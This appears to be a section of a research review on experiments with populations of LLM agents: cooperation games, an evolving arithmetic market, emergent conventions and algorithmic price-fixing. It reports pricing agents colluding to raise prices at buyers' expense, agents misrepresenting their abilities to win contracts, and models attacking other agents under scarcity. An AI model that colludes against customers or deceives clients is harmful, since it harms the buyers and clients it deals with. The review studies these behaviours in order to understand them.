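Newer models cooperate in some experiments and defect in others, partly because the games differ. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four recent models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which successful strategies multiplied, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. All six consistently defected when the agents played only once.

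Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. Contracts worked well, as did mediators to whom players could hand over their decisions. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so a contract that makes a lone defector transfer 1.5 to the cooperator removes the incentive to defect. Repeating the game worked much less well when partners kept changing. With these arrangements in place, simulated selection for higher payoffs made cooperation more common.

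This is good evidence for the first half of the optimistic reply, that competition can favour cooperation, but it doesn't support the second half. Tewolde and colleagues describe their approach as "morality-agnostic", and the agents usually gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices. Two sellers could use the same kind of contract to keep their prices high.

Without such arrangements, group size matters a great deal. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each user chose one of three models and gave it one of two attitudes, "collective" (also worded as "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial") or "selfish" (also worded in similar ways). The model wrote a strategy in words and turned it into a program, which played for 20 rounds. Assistants could not communicate,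 and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more.

The agents played three games. One was a public goods game. In another, the players suffered a loss unless at least half of them contributed to preventing it. In the third, they harvested a shared resource, such as a forest, which recovered only if enough of them held back. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the players' total payoff, scaled from 0 per cent (the lowest possible total) to 100 per cent (the highest).

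| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a loss | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think that group selection partly rescued cooperation in the small groups. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, about one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of collective assistants, and their users will do well enough for others to copy them. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in ten billion billion. Large random groups are much alike, so the between-group term in Price's equation is close to zero.

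Group size also changed the incentives in the public goods game. A contributor got back half of each contribution in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Selfishness was therefore more advantageous in the large groups, even without selection between groups.

The large groups also show a mild form of value erosion. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept cooperating fairly often in the public goods game even when told to be selfish, and groups made up entirely of its selfish strategies did well. Groups made up entirely of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies got almost the worst possible result. Yet 65 per cent of users in groups of 64 ended up with selfish GPT assistants, and only 16 per cent with selfish Gemini ones. The less cooperative form of selfishness became more common, which left nearly everyone worse off.

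These results may be too pessimistic about real assistants, which could have reputations, contracts and ways to negotiate. But the welfare score counts only the players, so it would miss losses to any other people or animals that depended on the forest.

### A market that nobody told the agents about

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of selection from the habits of the model that rewrites the agents' instructions. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same arithmetic problem, with five-digit numbers, in each of 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their standing instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The new agent's instructions were a reworded copy of those used by one of the five most profitable agents.

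Pilgrim and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment ten times each. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for errors but 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that they wrote. The third version had no money, and two randomly chosen agents dropped out each round.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
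|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An agent that was right 37 per cent of the time lost an average of 215 units per round to fines for wrong answers, net of its earnings, and one that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 to token charges. But surviving required different behaviour in each market. Where tokens cost money, the surviving instructions contained phrases such as "Silence is mandatory", and agents that did not write out their working usually got the answer wrong.

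No agent knew about the payments or received any feedback, so none could have planned to save money at the customer's expense. Selection on one trait changed another that nobody was paying for. A buyer who could not check the arithmetic would have received ten correct answers in a hundred. This is one of the few experiments to measure something that matters to a person outside the population, although the agents did not cooperate or even meet.

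Accuracy also rose in the version without selection, from 38 to 67 per cent, apparently because the model tends to add careful instructions when it rewords a prompt. With only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance. Without this comparison, however, readers might have credited selection with the whole improvement to 94 per cent in the market with fines. Other experiments that lack such a comparison could be misread in the same way.

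Pilgrim and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers in which competition directly worsened how agents treated people or clients. Ying and colleagues found that agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. El and Zou found that training models to win an audience's approval also increased harmful behaviour.

### Conventions that no single agent prefers

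When agents coordinate successfully, the norm they settle on can be arbitrary. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each agent pick a letter from a list of ten. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and did not know that it belonged to a larger group. Every population settled on a single letter, in most models within about 15 rounds.

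The letters were equally good, but populations chose some of them much more often than others, even when a single agent without any memories had no detectable preference. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, one model, Llama 3.1, picked M 51 per cent of the time at first, which is consistent with chance. A bias appeared after two meetings. Agents that had tried M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had failed with Q, then M, went back to Q in only 45 per cent. Such small asymmetries accumulated until M became the usual convention.

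Ashery and colleagues then introduced agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population to convert the rest, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used.

The experiment measured coordination, and the agents' points depended only on whether their letters matched. If Q and M had stood for a fair and an unfair way of treating loan applicants, the agents would have had the same incentives. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed which practice a population would adopt. Nobody has shown that biases about people arise in this way, and Ashery and colleagues suggest testing norms about gender and race next.

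### Price-fixing without instructions

In pricing experiments, cooperation between agents harms customers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two competing firms a pricing agent based on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, both agents set a price and then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also an AI. The agents could not communicate.

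The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. One version of the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. The other only repeated the importance of profit, and with those instructions the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would have. A later test with GPT-5.2 also produced high prices.

We can work out who pays for this from the demand formula that Fish and colleagues used. The buyers' benefit in the table is how much better off they are, in money, than if neither product existed.

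| | Both charge the competitive price | Both charge the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price (each unit costs 1 to supply) | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Units sold | 94 | 73 |
| Combined profit | 45 | 67 |
| Buyers' benefit | 72 | 33 |

The sellers gain about 23 and the buyers lose about 39. An experimenter who recorded only the agents' joint payoff would count this as successful cooperation.

Keeping prices high is cooperation in the ordinary sense, because each seller gives up an immediate gain. If one firm charges the monopoly price, the other can earn 41 in that period by undercutting it, instead of 34. It holds back because the first firm might cut its price too. The agents' written plans mentioned the danger of a price war, so Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent then set higher prices than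 it had originally. Sentences about undercutting led to lower prices. Both changes were small, at about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up, so avoiding a price war was probably only part of the reason the agents kept prices high.

Agents can also divide a market between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when deciding how much of several products to supply. Fish and colleagues also mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which models used messages to collude.

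Price-fixing by AI agents may be easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents patient by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and made others short-sighted.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
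| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on the other's past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Buyers did best when the sellers had trouble cooperating. Keppo and colleagues therefore suggest that governments restrict data-sharing between firms and encourage firms to use different algorithms. The evidence that using different algorithms helps is mixed. Prices stayed within 8 per cent of the competitive level when a language model faced an older type of learning program, but Fish and colleagues still found high prices when their firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Pairing models of different ability didn't help buyers either, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

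### Who decides what the agents want

Stavros Anagnou and Christoph Salge question how much such experiments reveal about the norms AI systems would develop by themselves (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026). They point out that the experimenter usually supplies both the rules of the world and the agent's goal. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to finish with as many units as possible, and Ashery and colleagues awarded points for matching. Game theory already predicts what players with those goals will tend to do. The models' training data also contains many textbooks and papers on public goods games and the prisoner's dilemma, so the models may play as those texts describe.

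Experiments on people have similar faults, since the students in Melbourne also played for payoffs that someone else had chosen. But as Anagnou and Salge say, we know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models will act on. A purchasing agent might have instructions to "get a good deal" while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and we can't tell from a payoff table which will matter more.

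The criticism applies less to some experiments than to others. A firm that buys a pricing agent would tell it to maximise profit, so the goal in the pricing experiments is realistic. The agents in the arithmetic market had no stated goal beyond answering the question, and there was no game for them to recognise.

A few experiments leave the agents' goals more open. In one that Anagnou and Salge describe, Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries written by people or by language models. The models chose the machine-written versions more often than human judges did, although nobody rewarded them for it. If such models made purchasing decisions, people who wrote their own descriptions would lose business. In another experiment, by Masumori and Ikegami, agents were told only that they would die if their energy ran out. When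 food was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents at rates of more than 80 per cent. Anagnou and Salge consider this weaker evidence about the models' existing tendencies, and a model could have been continuing a familiar kind of survival story.

Even when agents cooperate, their behaviour does not show why. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. In some versions, each agent privately reported what it thought others typically contributed and what it thought they should contribute. Asking these questions raised contributions in all four models tested, by 0.6 to 1.4 units out of a possible 10. In some versions, agents also rated each other, and low ratings made an agent less likely to get into good groups. The ratings correctly identified low contributors but did not make them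 give much more. Two populations could therefore contribute the same amount for different reasons, and might behave differently once the questions or ratings stopped.

### What a test of humane norms would need

An experiment could measure selection for humane norms directly if it included someone the agents could mistreat without suffering for it. For example, in the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, with a group of four, each contribution adds 2 units to the pot. Suppose each contribution also took 3 units from an outsider. If everyone contributed, the agents' combined payoff would rise from 4 to 8 units and their welfare score would be 100 per cent, while the outsider would lose 12 units.

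The experimenter could then offer a second project that harms nobody but adds only 1.8 units per contribution. The experimenter would record the outsider's losses but not let them affect which agents survive. If agents initially preferred the harmless project, the experimenter could see whether that preference lasted, and how much more profitable the harmful project had to be before the preference disappeared.

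The experimenter could separate concern from prudence by letting the outsider retaliate for, say, the first hundred generations, then removing that power to see whether the agents still spare it. The experimenter could also include a weak group member, whom the others can fine but who cannot fine anyone.

The weak member should also be able to leave, so that the experimenter could see whether the group gave it more than the minimum needed to keep it. Muralidharan and colleagues included expulsion, but expelled agents had no other group to join.

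The task should look like ordinary work, such as allocating deliveries or handling complaints, so that the models are less likely to recognise a famous game or a test of kindness. Groups should start with different norms, so that selection between groups has variation to act on. Some runs should have no selection, like those of Pilgrim and colleagues. If agents in the runs without selection treated the outsider just as well, their kindness would have come from how people had trained the models rather than from competition.
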